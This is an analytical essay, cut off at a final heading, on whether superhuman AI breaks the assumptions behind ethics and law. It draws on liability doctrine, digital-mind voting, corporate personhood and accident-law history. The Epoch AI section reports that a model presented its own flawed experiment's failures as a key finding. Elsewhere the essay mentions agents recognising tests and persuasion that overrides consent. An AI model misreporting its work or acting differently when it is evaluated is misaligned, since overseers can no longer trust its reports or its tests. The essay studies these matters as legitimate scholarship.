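# Does AI that surpasses human intelligence invalidate existing ethical and legal assumptions?

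## The assumptions at issue, and what it would mean for AI to surpass humans

People developed ethics and law for living with one another. Both rest on facts about people that hardly anyone has needed to write down: people can usually foresee the consequences of their actions, they dislike paying fines, and no one is vastly more intelligent than everyone else. These facts may not hold for artificial intelligence (AI). Companies now build AI agents, systems that pursue goals over many steps with little or no human direction at each step, and several openly aim to build agents more capable than any person.

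Scholars disagree about what would follow. On the discontinuity view, superhuman AI would make some factual assumptions of existing ethics and law false, so the old principles would fail or need new foundations. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects such problems in both legal theory and doctrine. Defenders of the continuity view reply that judges and legislators can apply existing principles to superhuman AI through interpretation and ordinary reform, as their predecessors did with railways and corporations. On the new-subjects view, existing principles survive if AI systems themselves acquire legal duties, rights or personality.

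### Five assumptions

The dispute is easier to judge when one identifies the specific factual assumptions that AI surpassing human intelligence would supposedly make false. Five come up repeatedly.

1. A harmful act traces to a human who controlled it and could foresee the result. A driver who looks down at her phone, misses a red light and hits a cyclist could have kept her eyes on the road, and she knew what cars do to cyclists.
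2. Sanctions deter those who are subject to the law. Plenty of people would leave the car in a loading bay for ten minutes if they were sure of getting away with it, and the chance of a ticket stops most of them.
3. Regulators can understand what they regulate and keep pace with it. A health inspector who finds raw chicken in a warm fridge knows what it means, and restaurant kitchens change little between one visit and the next.
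4. Persons are roughly equal in power and ability. Two neighbours who quarrel over a fence may differ in money and wits, but each can make the other's life unpleasant, so both gain from a rule that binds both.
5. Humans make, interpret and apply the law. A tenant who fights an eviction argues before a human judge, under a statute that elected humans passed, and can appeal to more humans if the judge gets it wrong.

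None of the five assumptions holds without exception. Small children foresee very little, some offenders are not deterred by prison, and a supermarket chain is far more powerful than any of its customers. Lawmakers have handled such exceptions with special rules, such as guardianship for children and consumer protection for shoppers, and this works as long as the exceptions stay limited. If AI agents that nobody could deter or understand came to make most of the important decisions in an economy, the exceptions would become the norm. Much of the disagreement is over whether that would happen.

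The worry that regulators will fall behind, which lawyers call the pacing problem, is also much older than AI agents. *A First Approach to Legal Obsolescence in an Age of Technological Change* (Salvador, 2026) reviews 62 works on obsolete law published between 1930 and 2024. Of the 50 published since 2000, 42 discuss technological change. They argue, roughly, that new technology is complex, so officials spend time and money learning what it does, and that it is hard to predict, so officials legislate on a guess. Because the pace of change keeps rising, they argue, each guess becomes outdated sooner than the last.

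### Blame and liability

To blame someone, in the ordinary moral sense, is to hold that they did wrong and have no good excuse. Philosophers usually hold that blame is justified only if the person had enough control over the act (the control condition) and knew, or should have known, what it might cause (the knowledge condition). These conditions go back at least to Aristotle, who held that acts are involuntary when done by force or because of ignorance.

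A driver who blacks out at the wheel, with no earlier sign of illness, fails the control condition, and few people would blame her for the crash. A nurse who injects a drug from a vial that the factory mislabelled controls the syringe but fails the knowledge condition, having no way of knowing what is in the vial. A nurse who didn't read a correct label would not have this excuse, because the nurse should have known. AI makes both conditions harder to meet. Engineers train current systems on data rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, so the people behind a system may neither choose nor expect a particular harmful act. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when blame seems called for but no person meets the conditions for it.

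Lawyers ask similar questions, though these vary between branches of law, and some branches hardly consider fault. Most crimes require a mental element (*mens rea*), such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. In the simplest case, a person intends a result when they act in order to bring it about. Negligence, which belongs mainly to civil law, is liability for harm that someone caused by failing to take reasonable care, even without ill will. It depends largely on foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have expected harm of that general kind. For example, a shopkeeper who mops the floor and puts out no sign may be negligent if a customer slips.

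Strict liability does not require proof of fault. Someone who keeps a tiger is liable for the harm it does, however secure the cage was. Under vicarious liability, one party is liable for another's wrong, as when a bakery must pay for a crash its driver caused while making deliveries. Product liability applies to manufacturers and sellers whose defective products injure people. In many countries the victim need not show that anyone was careless, although deciding whether a design was defective tends to involve asking whether the manufacturer took reasonable care.

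All of this assumes a defendant with legal personality, the capacity to hold legal rights and duties. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, explains that nearly all legal systems recognise two kinds of legal person. Natural persons have legal personality simply because they are human, and juridical persons have it because a state granted it to them. Most juridical persons are companies and other associations, but they also include temples in India and a river in New Zealand. AI agents lack legal personality, so anyone they harm must find a human or a company to sue.

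These doctrines depend on the human behind the act to very different degrees. Chesterman points out that negligence and vicarious liability presume a chain of human causation, and when a self-driving car kills a pedestrian, the death may be hard to trace to any human decision. Strict liability requires an owner, keeper or maker, but that person's state of mind hardly matters. An AI system whose acts nobody could foresee would therefore pose a much greater problem for criminal law and negligence than for a strict liability rule like the one about tigers. The claim that AI defeats "the law of liability" is too general to be true or false as it stands.

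### What "invalidates" can mean

The word "invalidate" is also imprecise. The best guide to it is older work on technology and law, most of it not about AI. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, starts by observing that lawmakers write rules for a particular technical setting and build in assumptions about what is possible. Traffic codes limit speed but not altitude because cars do not fly. In a newer example that Salvador borrows, New York requires drivers to keep at least one hand on the wheel, which makes sense only if a car with no hand on the wheel is out of control.

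When an assumption of this sort gives way, a rule can fail in any of three ways.

A legal assumption can lose its justification even when it remains easy to apply. A California statute of 1872 treated the child of a wife living with her husband as indisputably legitimate unless the husband was impotent, presumably to spare courts from guessing at paternity. By the 1930s litigants were using blood tests as evidence, and courts had less and less need to guess, but California did not change the rule to let such tests count until 1980.

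A rule may also stop applying to the case that matters. The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 was meant to compensate copyright owners for digital copying, which at the time meant digital tape. People later moved their copying to the internet. The Act is still in force, and Bennett Moses sees no real reason to repeal it, but the great majority of copying now falls outside its terms, even though the reason for compensating owners has not changed.

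The last possibility is that a rule still applies, and the reason for it still holds, but nobody can enforce it. Critics have said this about bans on doping in sport. They argue that once chemists produce a drug that no test detects, the ban still applies to an athlete who takes it but does nothing to stop her. Easier evasion weakens enforcement to a lesser degree, as when speeding drivers buy radar detectors.

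Salvador would add rules that begin to do harm, such as the old doctrine that a landowner's property extended up to the heavens, which American courts rejected once there were aeroplanes. This can count as an extreme case of a rule losing its justification.

The three kinds of failure need different remedies. When a rule has lost its reason, a legislature can repeal it or find a new reason for it. A statute that misses its target needs wider wording, and an unenforceable ban needs better detection or a different person to punish. The differences are quite sharp in the case of AI. A criminal statute that begins "any person who" does not reach an AI agent that is not a person in law, but a legislature could quickly reword it. If an AI agent could hide its thefts from every investigator, the law of theft would be unenforceable against it, but theft would still be just as wrong. Suppose, though,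 that people owe each other equal rights *because* they are roughly equal in ability. Then the arrival of a far more able being would remove a reason for those rights, and neither redrafting nor better policing would restore it. Evidence for one of these failures is not evidence for the others, though writers on the subject do conflate them.

In the historical cases, a rule failed but its purpose survived. California did not stop settling who a child's father is, and nobody concluded from internet copying that authors deserve no pay. A strong discontinuity view has to claim that a principle itself fails, which these precedents do not show. In an earlier article, *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, Bennett Moses went further and argued that most new technology leaves the law with no need to catch up. Killing someone with a device designed last week, for example, is murder just as it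 is with bare hands. That is a fair warning against excitement about new technology, but the example assumes that a human is holding the device, and AI agents put that assumption in doubt.

Engineers alone cannot settle whether a rule is obsolete. Salvador concludes from the 62 works that doing so requires both an empirical finding that circumstances have falsified the rule's assumptions and a value judgment about whether its effects are still mostly desirable.

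### Superintelligence, and AI in late 2026

Superintelligence is AI that outperforms humans in almost all cognitive tasks, though definitions vary slightly. Kolt describes AI agents that generally outperform humans in cognitive tasks and economically valuable activities, whereas Chesterman describes entities that surpass human cognition in every domain. Under Chesterman's definition, a system that surpassed humans in every domain but one would not qualify. Neither definition mentions consciousness. The number of AI systems also matters. Kolt cites Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in which great numbers of AI models work together, some of them for weeks without supervision.

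"Outperforms humans" leaves open which humans. For many tasks, outperforming the average person is much easier than outperforming the best specialist. The comparison can also be with an organization. A regulator has staff, a budget and computers of its own, so it could still outperform an AI agent that is more intelligent than any of its officials.

Superhuman performance in a single field is different and much more common. Pocket calculators are superhuman at long division, and contract law did not change because of them. But the kind of field in which machines excel has changed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude, the company's AI model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed and the most famous open problem in mathematics. According to *An Anthropic mathematician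 just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of an argument, rather than as an ordinary paper. The next day, independent mathematicians reported that several checking programs had confirmed every step. Also on November 20, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Their result was stronger than the one OpenAI had released in September.

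TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) reports that no human can read the Riemann proof. This has mixed implications for the assumption that regulators understand what they regulate. People can evidently rely on a result that none of them can follow, provided they trust the program that checks it. But mathematics is unusual in having such programs, and there is none that can certify that an AI agent's business plan is lawful.

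The results are different for ordinary office work. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has been testing models on its own staff's tasks and grading the output by hand against the standards it sets for human work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models in November, and none met those standards, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results. The six included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

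*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which the two leading models of the day both met 65% of the grading criteria on average. Epoch would still have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces of work if a human had submitted it. The models did better at clearly defined jobs, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, ran a pilot experiment that limited the tested models' output so tightly that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. An AI system that mistakes its own error for a result may be released within weeks of one that can help solve a problem from 1859.

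The Epoch result should still be discounted somewhat, because it covers one small organisation whose own staff set the tasks and the standard. Epoch also dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 had become good enough at it, and Epoch now partly automates that step. As a result, the test is weighted towards tasks that models still do badly.

Even among technical fields, leading in one does not mean leading in another. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reported that the model scored 170 on Epoch's mathematics index, a record at the time, but 164 on software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Both models have since had successors. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at the evaluation group METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the newest models'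 abilities relevant to AI research itself are growing fast and getting harder to measure.

AI in late 2026 is therefore superhuman at some tasks but is not superintelligence on either definition. How much that matters depends on the assumption in question. An AI agent that was superhuman only at breaking into computers, or only at hiding money, could defeat the people who enforce the law against it, even if it was bad at other work. The assumption that persons are roughly equal is harder to upset, because a being that beats everyone at mathematics but fails at routine office work is hardly their superior in general. The authority of human judges and legislators is also harder to upset, because their work is extremely open-ended.

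## The case that superhuman AI breaks these assumptions

Supporters of the discontinuity view seldom lay it out step by step, but most of what they write fits one short argument:

1. A norm of ethics or law presupposes some fact about the agents it governs.
2. Superhuman AI makes that fact false.
3. A norm whose presupposition is false loses its justification, stops applying to the cases that matter, or loses its force because nobody can enforce it.

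If all three premises are true of a norm, superhuman AI makes that norm fail.

The same reasoning applies to other technologies. Before in vitro fertilisation, giving birth to a child proved that a woman was its mother, and the law relied on this. As *Does technology require new law?* explains, a woman can now bear a child from another woman's egg, so the birth mother and the genetic mother may be different women. Lawyers could no longer take the old rule for granted, and few people would call that conclusion speculative.

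For most rules, the second premise is the harder one to defend. A critic can accept that parking fines work only if drivers dislike losing money, yet doubt that AI agents will be indifferent to penalties or that there will be enough of them to matter. When someone claims that basic moral principles will fail too, the first premise becomes the harder one. A parking fine clearly relies on a fact about drivers, but it is much less obvious that "everyone's suffering matters" relies on a fact about human beings that AI could change.

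The third premise needs a limit, because an assumption can be false for AI agents and still true for people. Fines, for example, will still deter human drivers even if they don't deter machines. But the failure affects humans too when they and AI agents take part in the same system, such as a market or an election.

### Why superintelligence might not be one more invention

Bennett Moses points out that most inventions leave the law unchanged, which seems to count against the second premise. But she uses Donald Schön's definition of technology, which covers tools and methods "by which human capability is extended", and so she takes a human user for granted.

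The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) that a general superintelligence could take the initiative and make its own plans, so it might be better to think of it as an agent than as a tool. Its motives need not resemble human ones. Its only goal might be to serve one particular person, or to make as many paperclips as possible. Once the first one existed, further copies would cost almost nothing beyond the hardware. Bostrom also thought superintelligence might arrive suddenly, perhaps within days of roughly human-level AI rather than years.

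These claims bear directly on the assumptions in dispute. If an AI agent makes its own plans, it is harder to trace a harm to a human who controlled it. The threat of prison may not deter an agent whose only goal is to make paperclips. A regulator that needs two years to draft a rule can do little about a change that takes a week. Bostrom also listed technologies that superintelligence would probably invent, including cures for ageing and weapons that could disarm a nuclear power. These would transform human life, but most would not falsify assumptions about who acts and why.

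But Bostrom's argument shows only that an AI agent *could* have alien motives, while the second premise requires that real ones will. Bostrom himself says that designers would choose a superintelligence's original goals, and that one that started out friendly to humans would have no reason to make itself hostile. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011) warn against asking whether AIs in general will be good or evil. They write that the right response is "Exactly which AI design are you talking about?" So whether the second premise comes true depends partly on what developers build. If they could reliably build agents that respect the law for its own sake, many legal assumptions would survive.

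Kolt's case depends less on a sudden leap. As AI agents become more capable and independent, Kolt expects them to take on three legal roles, as subjects of law, consumers of law, and producers and enforcers of law. Together these roles would undermine legal theories and doctrines that assume law comes from humans.

Kolt's main example is a start-up whose single human founder sets three AI agents to work and leaves them unsupervised, a scenario Kolt insists is not hypothetical. One agent scrapes websites for market research, another searches patent databases for prototype ideas, and the third writes growth forecasts for investors. The first may have breached the websites' terms of service, the second may have infringed someone's patent, and the third may have made claims that amount to fraud. Kolt calls the agents *de facto* subjects of law because their actions either comply with the law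 or break it, even though they have no legal personality.

The agents would also have uses for the law. The research agent might sign a contract with a supplier for non-public data, and it would have a reason to sue if the supplier failed to deliver. An AI agent cannot bring a lawsuit in its own name, but Kolt notes that it might hire a human to help. Several websites already offer people for this purpose.

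The third role, making and applying the law, is further from ordinary business. In 2023 a city government in Brazil used AI to draft legislation, and the United Arab Emirates has indicated that it plans to do the same nationally. Some US federal judges have used AI to research case law and draft opinions. Kolt expects that AI agents may later decide which laws to enforce and against whom. An agent that helped write cryptocurrency rules could make them lenient for agents that trade in cryptocurrency. AI models have already helped write rules for AI on a small scale, at Anthropic's invitation. The document that Anthropic wrote to guide its Claude models lists several of them among its authors, and they supplied first drafts of some passages.

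This worries Kolt because one obvious remedy is to design AI agents that obey the law, which becomes circular if AI agents also write the law. A more mundane danger is that only a few companies make leading models, so an agent that drafts a bill and an agent that later interprets it in court may run on the same model and share its mistakes.

The start-up example shows how the problem could begin with ordinary agents, because they work without supervision. It does not prove that the old assumptions are false, since a victim can still sue the human founder and nothing the agents do requires superhuman ability. Kolt also argues that punishment may not deter such agents, and that the rule of law suffers if AI agents write law that people cannot understand.

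Better compliance with the law would not solve every problem, either. Kolt borrows a scenario from the security researcher Bruce Schneier, in which someone gives an AI system all the world's laws and financial information and tells it to maximize profit legally. Schneier expects it to find many new loopholes, some of them too complicated for people to notice. Human accountants also look for loopholes, but slowly enough that legislators can close some of them. Kolt adds that billions of agents could each make small, fast decisions that are harmless individually but destructive in total. The law would then have failed to prevent harm even though no agent broke it.

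### Precepts that depend on circumstances

Even if AI falsifies an assumption, it matters what kind of norm depended on it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky distinguish basic moral truths from the "mid-level" principles that people use from day to day. People tend to forget that mid-level principles hold only under certain conditions, because those conditions almost never change in human life.

One of their examples is a prison sentence. Suppose a computer runs a mind a thousand times faster than a human brain, and a court sentences that mind to four years. The prisoner would experience four thousand years of punishment if the court means calendar years, but would be free in about a day and a half if it means years as the prisoner experiences them. The principle that punishment should fit the crime still makes sense here, but "four years" was only a good way of applying it because a year feels about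 as long to one human as to another.

Norms about having children depend on many more such conditions. A human child has two genetic parents, who can do little to choose its character. Pregnancy takes nine months, and the child needs fifteen to twenty years to grow up and inherits none of its parents' skills. An AI agent that copied itself would immediately produce an adult that knew everything the original knew, and the new copy could copy itself straight away.

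### One person, a million votes

Suppose a country decides that certain AI agents are persons and gives them the vote. If one of them and all its copies each make a new copy every hour, there will be 1,024 of them after ten hours and about 8.6 billion after 33, more than the number of humans alive.

A doubling time of an hour is a reasonable guess, since Bostrom and Yudkowsky suggest minutes or hours as long as hardware is available. In practice hardware would run short, because each copy needs a computer to run on. The election would still be vulnerable, because anyone who could pay for computers could add voters. If it cost five dollars to keep a copy running through polling day, someone with five million dollars could add a million voters who all agreed with each other.

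"One person, one vote" is therefore incompatible with unlimited freedom to reproduce, at least if an equal vote is to mean an equal say. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) conclude that a democracy would have to deny equal votes to some persons, restrict the creation of new persons who would qualify to vote, or let political power go to whoever can afford the most copies. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) likewise expect that society would have to change the voting rule or regulate the mass production of minds.

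One way to change the voting rule, described by Bostrom and colleagues, is to make a voter share a single vote with any copies it makes. The family as a whole would never gain influence, which removes the incentive to copy. If the number of copies doubled every hour, each would hold slightly less than a millionth of a vote after twenty hours. This is hard on a copy who becomes quite different from the original over the next thirty years. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed giving more voting power to minds that run on faster computers, which would make it useless to flood an election with slow, cheap copies. It would also favour anyone who could afford a fast computer.

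Unlimited reproduction would clash with the welfare state too. In rich and middle-income countries, people may have as many children as they like, and society supports the children whose parents cannot. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a digital mind that wants the largest family possible. It copies itself, and its copies want the same thing, so they keep copying until they cannot pay for electricity. The state then provides basic support, and the copying continues. If the family grows faster than the economy, the money runs out, and either some copies die or somebody stops them from reproducing.

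The voting example depends on a large assumption, that AI agents are persons with a right to vote. A country could avoid the electoral problem by giving no AI agent the vote, but anyone who holds the new-subjects view would still have to say whether that treated the agents unjustly. The example doesn't depend on superintelligence, because a million copies of a mind of average ability would swamp a city election as easily as a million geniuses.

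It is also unclear how many persons there would be. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, concede that an exact copy might be a new person or only another instance of the same one. If a million identical copies are one person, they are entitled to one vote, and the difficulty arises only when they begin to differ. *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* goes much further, arguing that proposals to adapt human rights to digital minds are too conservative because the concepts in which people wrote those rights will not survive the arrival of superintelligence. Copying gives that argument some support, since people have never had to count persons who could split in two. But even if the concept of a person is unclear for digital minds, it could still be useful for human voters, who would remain easy to count.

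### Whether basic principles fail as well

The copying example undermines a voting rule but, if anything, supports the principle behind it, that everyone should have an equal say. People object to a million purchased votes because they hold that principle, and their objection would have no basis if AI had invalidated it.

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen turned this kind of observation into a general thesis. *Cohen on facts and principles* (2003), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, sets out the core of the argument. Whenever a fact supports a principle, the explanation must involve a more basic principle, which one would still hold even if the fact turned out to be false. For example, the fact that nobody can create voters overnight supports "one person, one vote" because everyone should have an equal say. If some fact supports that principle in turn, the explanation must involve a still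 more basic one. *On the Theoretical Significance of G.A. Cohen’s Fact-Insensitivity Thesis* explains that this chain of reasons can end only in a principle that does not rest on any fact.

If Cohen is right, no discovery about AI could refute anyone's most basic principles, and the first premise of the strongest discontinuity view is false. There are still two possible replies. First, a principle may be true but not apply. Pogge (2008), in *Cohen to the Rescue!*, distinguishes facts that a principle mentions from facts that must hold before it applies at all. A principle of fair play between rivals of similar strength might be true in every possible world and still not apply in a world where one rival is a million times stronger. Second, a principle may survive but be too vague to help. "Everyone should have an equal say" does not settle whether a million identical copies count as one person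 or a million.

A basic principle can also survive, apply clearly, and demand something most people would hate. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy needed to keep one human alive for a month could keep ten digital minds running for a year, which is 120 months of digital life for each month of human life. Anyone who thinks scarce resources should go where they do the most good, and that the digital minds' lives matter as much as human lives, has a powerful reason to give them the energy. The principle is the same as before, but humans would no longer be its main beneficiaries. Shulman and Bostrom think that ignoring such minds' interests could be a moral catastrophe, but that respecting them naively could be disastrous for humanity.

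Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn try to avoid choosing between moral theories. They ask how superintelligence should change the policies of people who already disagree. They start from the weight each person gives to an aim today, such as economic equality, and look for adjustments to suit the new circumstances that would push people of many different outlooks in the same direction. They compare the result to a vector field, a map in which an arrow at each point shows which way to move from there.

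By their calculation, the world economy would have to become 50 to 75 times larger than it was in 2017 before 5% of its output could give everyone on Earth a guaranteed income of $40,000 a year. After growth on that scale, someone who cares only slightly about poverty would have much more reason to support the policy than today, and someone who cares a lot would have even more. Similarly, if a country became so rich that 0.1% of its income could give everyone in the world an excellent life, giving 0.1% rather than nothing would matter enormously, while raising that to 10% might hardly matter.

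No one in these examples gives up a value. According to these arguments, some entrenched norms would have to go and others would need rewording or stronger protection, but the changes are all judged by aims that people already have. This claim is more modest than the claim that ethics would collapse, and the arguments for it are much better. A defender of ordinary reform could accept much of it, so defenders of the discontinuity and continuity views have less to disagree about. They still disagree about how many norms would need to change and whether legislators would have time to change them.

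### Preparing for something that may not happen

Critics can fairly object that all this is speculation about something nobody has properly defined. Kolt grants that there are compelling reasons to doubt that superintelligence is feasible or desirable. Bostrom and colleagues assume its arrival this century and say they have not offered enough evidence to make it plausible.

They answer that well-considered international norms and institutions typically take years or decades to build, and a fast transition to superintelligence might not allow that long. Domestic reform can be just as slow, as California's decades of delay over blood tests in paternity cases showed. Bostrom argued in 2003 that the stakes made superintelligence worth serious thought even if it had only a small chance of arriving soon.

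This is a good reason to prepare, but it is not evidence that the assumptions will fail. A legislature that acts too early, on a guess, may have to undo the law later, according to the works that Salvador reviewed. It makes sense to study now how elections could cope with voters who copy themselves, but rewriting the voting rules would be premature while no AI agent has the vote. Bostrom and colleagues put much of their emphasis on flexibility. They want governments that can adapt rules quickly or, failing that, slow the technology down until the rules are ready.

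The complaint about definitions is easier to answer, because the argument does not need the word "superintelligence". For each norm, one can ask which ability would make the factual assumption behind it false. Bostrom's 2003 paper set aside systems that are superhuman in a single field, so its case for a complete break with the past does not apply to them. A machine that only proves theorems, for example, would not remove the need for further human inventions. But several of the features Bostrom listed do not require superhuman ability in any field. An AI agent of middling intelligence could be easy to copy, act without supervision and have strange motives.

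A single superhuman skill, persuasion, could undermine the role of consent in ethics and law. Consent distinguishes a gift from a theft and surgery from an assault. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a "super-persuader", an AI system that could talk almost anyone into almost any deal, even if it had no skill in chemistry or engineering. If such a system existed, a person's agreement would no longer be good evidence that a deal was acceptable, and courts could no longer treat consent as nearly sufficient. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that consent might count only if the person had a capable AI adviser or if an AI guardian approved the transaction. They compare this with the extra protection the law already gives to children and to adults with cognitive impairments.

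## The case that existing principles can be extended

People who think existing principles can be extended can accept that superhuman AI would make some of the factual assumptions behind existing rules false, but they deny that it would invalidate the principles. They think that when circumstances change, a judge or legislator should ask what a rule was for and work out what that purpose now requires. Lawyers have done this with many inventions, so anyone who predicts that the approach will fail for AI has to explain why AI would be different.

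### The law of the horse

The best-known defence of this attitude is *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (Easterbrook, 1996), a talk that Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, gave at a University of Chicago conference on the law of cyberspace. He compared the conference's subject to a course on the law of the horse. Many court cases involve people selling horses, racing them or being kicked by them. But Easterbrook argued that a student who read every case about kicks would still not understand the law of injuries, and would do better to study general rules and then apply them to horses. For the internet, he advised developing a sound law of intellectual property and then applying it to computer networks.

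Easterbrook also argued that lawyers know little about computers and are usually wrong in their predictions about new technology, so any law they tailor to it will probably fit badly. They had not even settled how copyright applied to photocopiers. Still, Easterbrook wanted some reforms, including clearer copyright rules and property rights in internet domain names, which people were claiming on a first-come, first-served basis.

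The argument from ignorance about future AI poses a problem for the view that existing principles can be extended, because a lawyer who cannot predict what AI will do also cannot predict that the old rules will be adequate. The argument better supports choosing general rules over specific ones. Unlike a duty to take reasonable care, a statute about chatbots relies on a guess about what chatbots will be like in ten years.

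Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who was in the audience, later replied in *The Law of the Horse* (1999). Shops can refuse to sell pornography to children because a shopkeeper can see who is a child. Lessig observed that a boy could wear a false moustache or walk on stilts, but he would fool few people. Legislators had relied on this without having to think about it. Website operators in 1999 could not see their visitors, so the rule became very hard to enforce online, even though its purpose was as good as ever. Privacy had a similar problem. A customer would notice a shop assistant who followed her around taking notes, and could leave, but she would not notice a website recording what she did.

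Lessig's remedy was to change the technology. A law could require browsers to have a children's mode that identified the user to websites as a minor, and require websites to block those users from adult material. He expected this to be easy to enforce because two companies made 90% of browsers.

Lessig disagreed with Easterbrook about whether cyberspace deserved study, but Lessig's proposals also kept the law's old purposes. The same method suits AI agents. Lawmakers can look for facts they have relied on without noticing, such as that a swindler needs sleep and can telephone only one victim at a time, and then decide whether to change the rule or the AI system. Changing the system will be harder if anyone can download a capable model and alter it, since there may be no equivalent of the two browser companies.

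### What happened to the railways and the sky

Judges often extend a rule by analogy, applying it to a new case that shares the feature that justified the old decision. They also apply open standards such as "reasonable care", whose requirements can change with technology while the wording stays the same. If a hospital buys an AI tool that misses most cases of sepsis, a court can ask whether a careful hospital would have tested the tool on its own patients first. When neither method gives a good answer, legislators can pass a statute, as California did when it barred defendants from arguing in their defense that an AI system acted autonomously.

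Accident law shows how much can change as existing principles are extended. In *Hyperlaw*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) describes how railways and heavy machinery made accidents more frequent and severe. Businesses had been strictly liable for the harm they caused, but in railway and industrial cases the law moved to negligence. If sparks from a locomotive burn down a barn, strict liability requires the farmer to show only that the engine started the fire. Under negligence, he must also show that the company was careless, perhaps because it fitted no spark guard.

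In the twentieth century, consumer products became more complicated and supply chains longer, so buyers could rarely prove what had gone wrong in the factory. Under strict liability for defective products, buyers no longer had to prove this.

Throughout these changes, an injured person could still sue whoever ran the railway or made the product, and a court still decided who should bear the loss. But what the victim had to prove changed twice. Someone harmed by an AI system that even its makers cannot explain is in much the same position as the buyer of a faulty kettle, so strict liability is an obvious principle to extend. Adapting the law can also leave victims worse off, as it did in the railway cases, when many had to bear losses that companies would previously have paid for.

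It also took decades. Thompson argues that AI could speed up this kind of change by making lawsuits cheaper. Suppose someone sues for $10,000 and thinks she has a 60% chance of winning, while the defendant puts her chance at 40%. If a trial costs each side $3,000, she will settle for anything above $3,000 and he will pay up to $7,000, so both would accept any amount in between. If AI cuts the cost to $500 each, she wants at least $5,500 and he will pay at most $4,500. No settlement satisfies both, so they go to trial, and the judge gets a chance to revise the law.

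Thompson suggests that courts might adjust accident law to driverless cars this way in a decade or less. The prediction is less certain for business disputes, because AI also helps people write more complete contracts, which leave less to sue over. Overloaded courts could also raise their fees. A decade is a long time in AI, so this only partly answers the worry that law will fall behind.

Aviation required judges to limit an old right of landowners. Under the doctrine, a landowner's property reached up to the heavens, so a pilot crossing the United States would have trespassed on every property along the way. In statutes of 1926 and 1938, Congress claimed sovereignty over the nation's airspace and gave citizens a right to fly through it above the minimum safe altitudes that regulators set.

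That left open the question of the air just above the ground. The Causby family raised chickens on 2.8 acres near an airport outside Greensboro, North Carolina. From 1942, military planes landing there passed 83 feet above the farm and 18 feet above its tallest tree. The noise frightened the chickens into flying at the walls. About 150 died, and the family gave up the business. They sued the government for taking their property without paying for it.

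The government replied that its planes had kept to an approved flight path and that nobody owns air they have not built in. In *United States v. Causby* (1946), the Supreme Court rejected the old doctrine, which it said "has no place in the modern world." But the Court also held that landowners must control the air immediately above their land, or nobody could safely put up a house or a fence. It reasoned by analogy that the low and frequent flights had taken something from the family, just as an elevated railway built over the farm at the same height would have, even if no pillar touched the ground.

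The family therefore lost any claim to the distant sky but kept the use of their land. The justices could separate the two because they knew that the main reason for owning the air was to be able to use the land below it. Justice Hugo Black did not want to bring back the old doctrine, but he dissented because he thought that aviation was about to grow quickly and that a constitutional ruling would make it harder for Congress to adjust the rules later. His worry applies more strongly to AI, which changes faster than aeroplanes did.

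### The corporation

Corporations may be a closer comparison to AI agents than aeroplanes are, because corporations make plans, at least in the sense that their staff make and carry out plans that belong to none of them personally. A corporation can outlive its founders by centuries and build an airliner, which no individual could build or even fully understand. Yet governments tax corporations, fine them, inspect their accounts and sometimes dissolve them. Outperforming every individual is therefore not enough to put an agent beyond the law.

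Legislators and judges adapted the law to corporations without new moral foundations. Chesterman traces the corporate form from medieval guilds and church institutions to the joint-stock companies of the seventeenth century, and says it served practical purposes such as continuity and limiting risk. When owners used companies to commit fraud, courts began to "pierce the corporate veil" and hold the owners responsible.

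But when the law holds a company to account, it relies at every step on people who know something and have something to lose. If a chemical firm plans to dump waste in a river at night, the lorry driver can refuse to go. If he goes, an investigator can question him and offer him leniency for testifying against his manager. The manager fears prison, and the shareholders dislike paying fines, which gives them a reason to replace managers who break the law.

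Chesterman thinks the analogy between AI systems and corporations fails because a corporation's decisions can ultimately be traced to people, whereas an AI system's actions may be opaque even to its creators. If an AI agent arranged the dumping through a string of online contractors, each of whom thought the load was harmless, the investigator might find nobody who knew the plan. The firm's owner could still be fined, but might know as little about what happened as the founder in Kolt's start-up example.

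AI has one advantage in this comparison, which is that an investigator could put copies of an AI agent in the same situation a thousand times to see how often they break the law. This is impossible with a human manager. The results might be unreliable, however, since a capable agent might recognise the test. Corporations are also a less comforting precedent than they first appear. Chesterman complains that a legal form invented to limit risk now shelters power, and companies have harmed many people while obeying the law.

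For the near term, Chesterman would strengthen existing rules on liability and agency. Developers would have to make their systems' code traceable, those responsible would have strict duties of oversight, and someone would have to set money aside for possible victims. Contract law already takes a similar approach in the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which recognises contracts that computer programs make on people's behalf without treating the programs as persons. These measures copy what works for corporations by making somebody with money and a reason to be careful responsible for what happens.

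### AI as a normal technology

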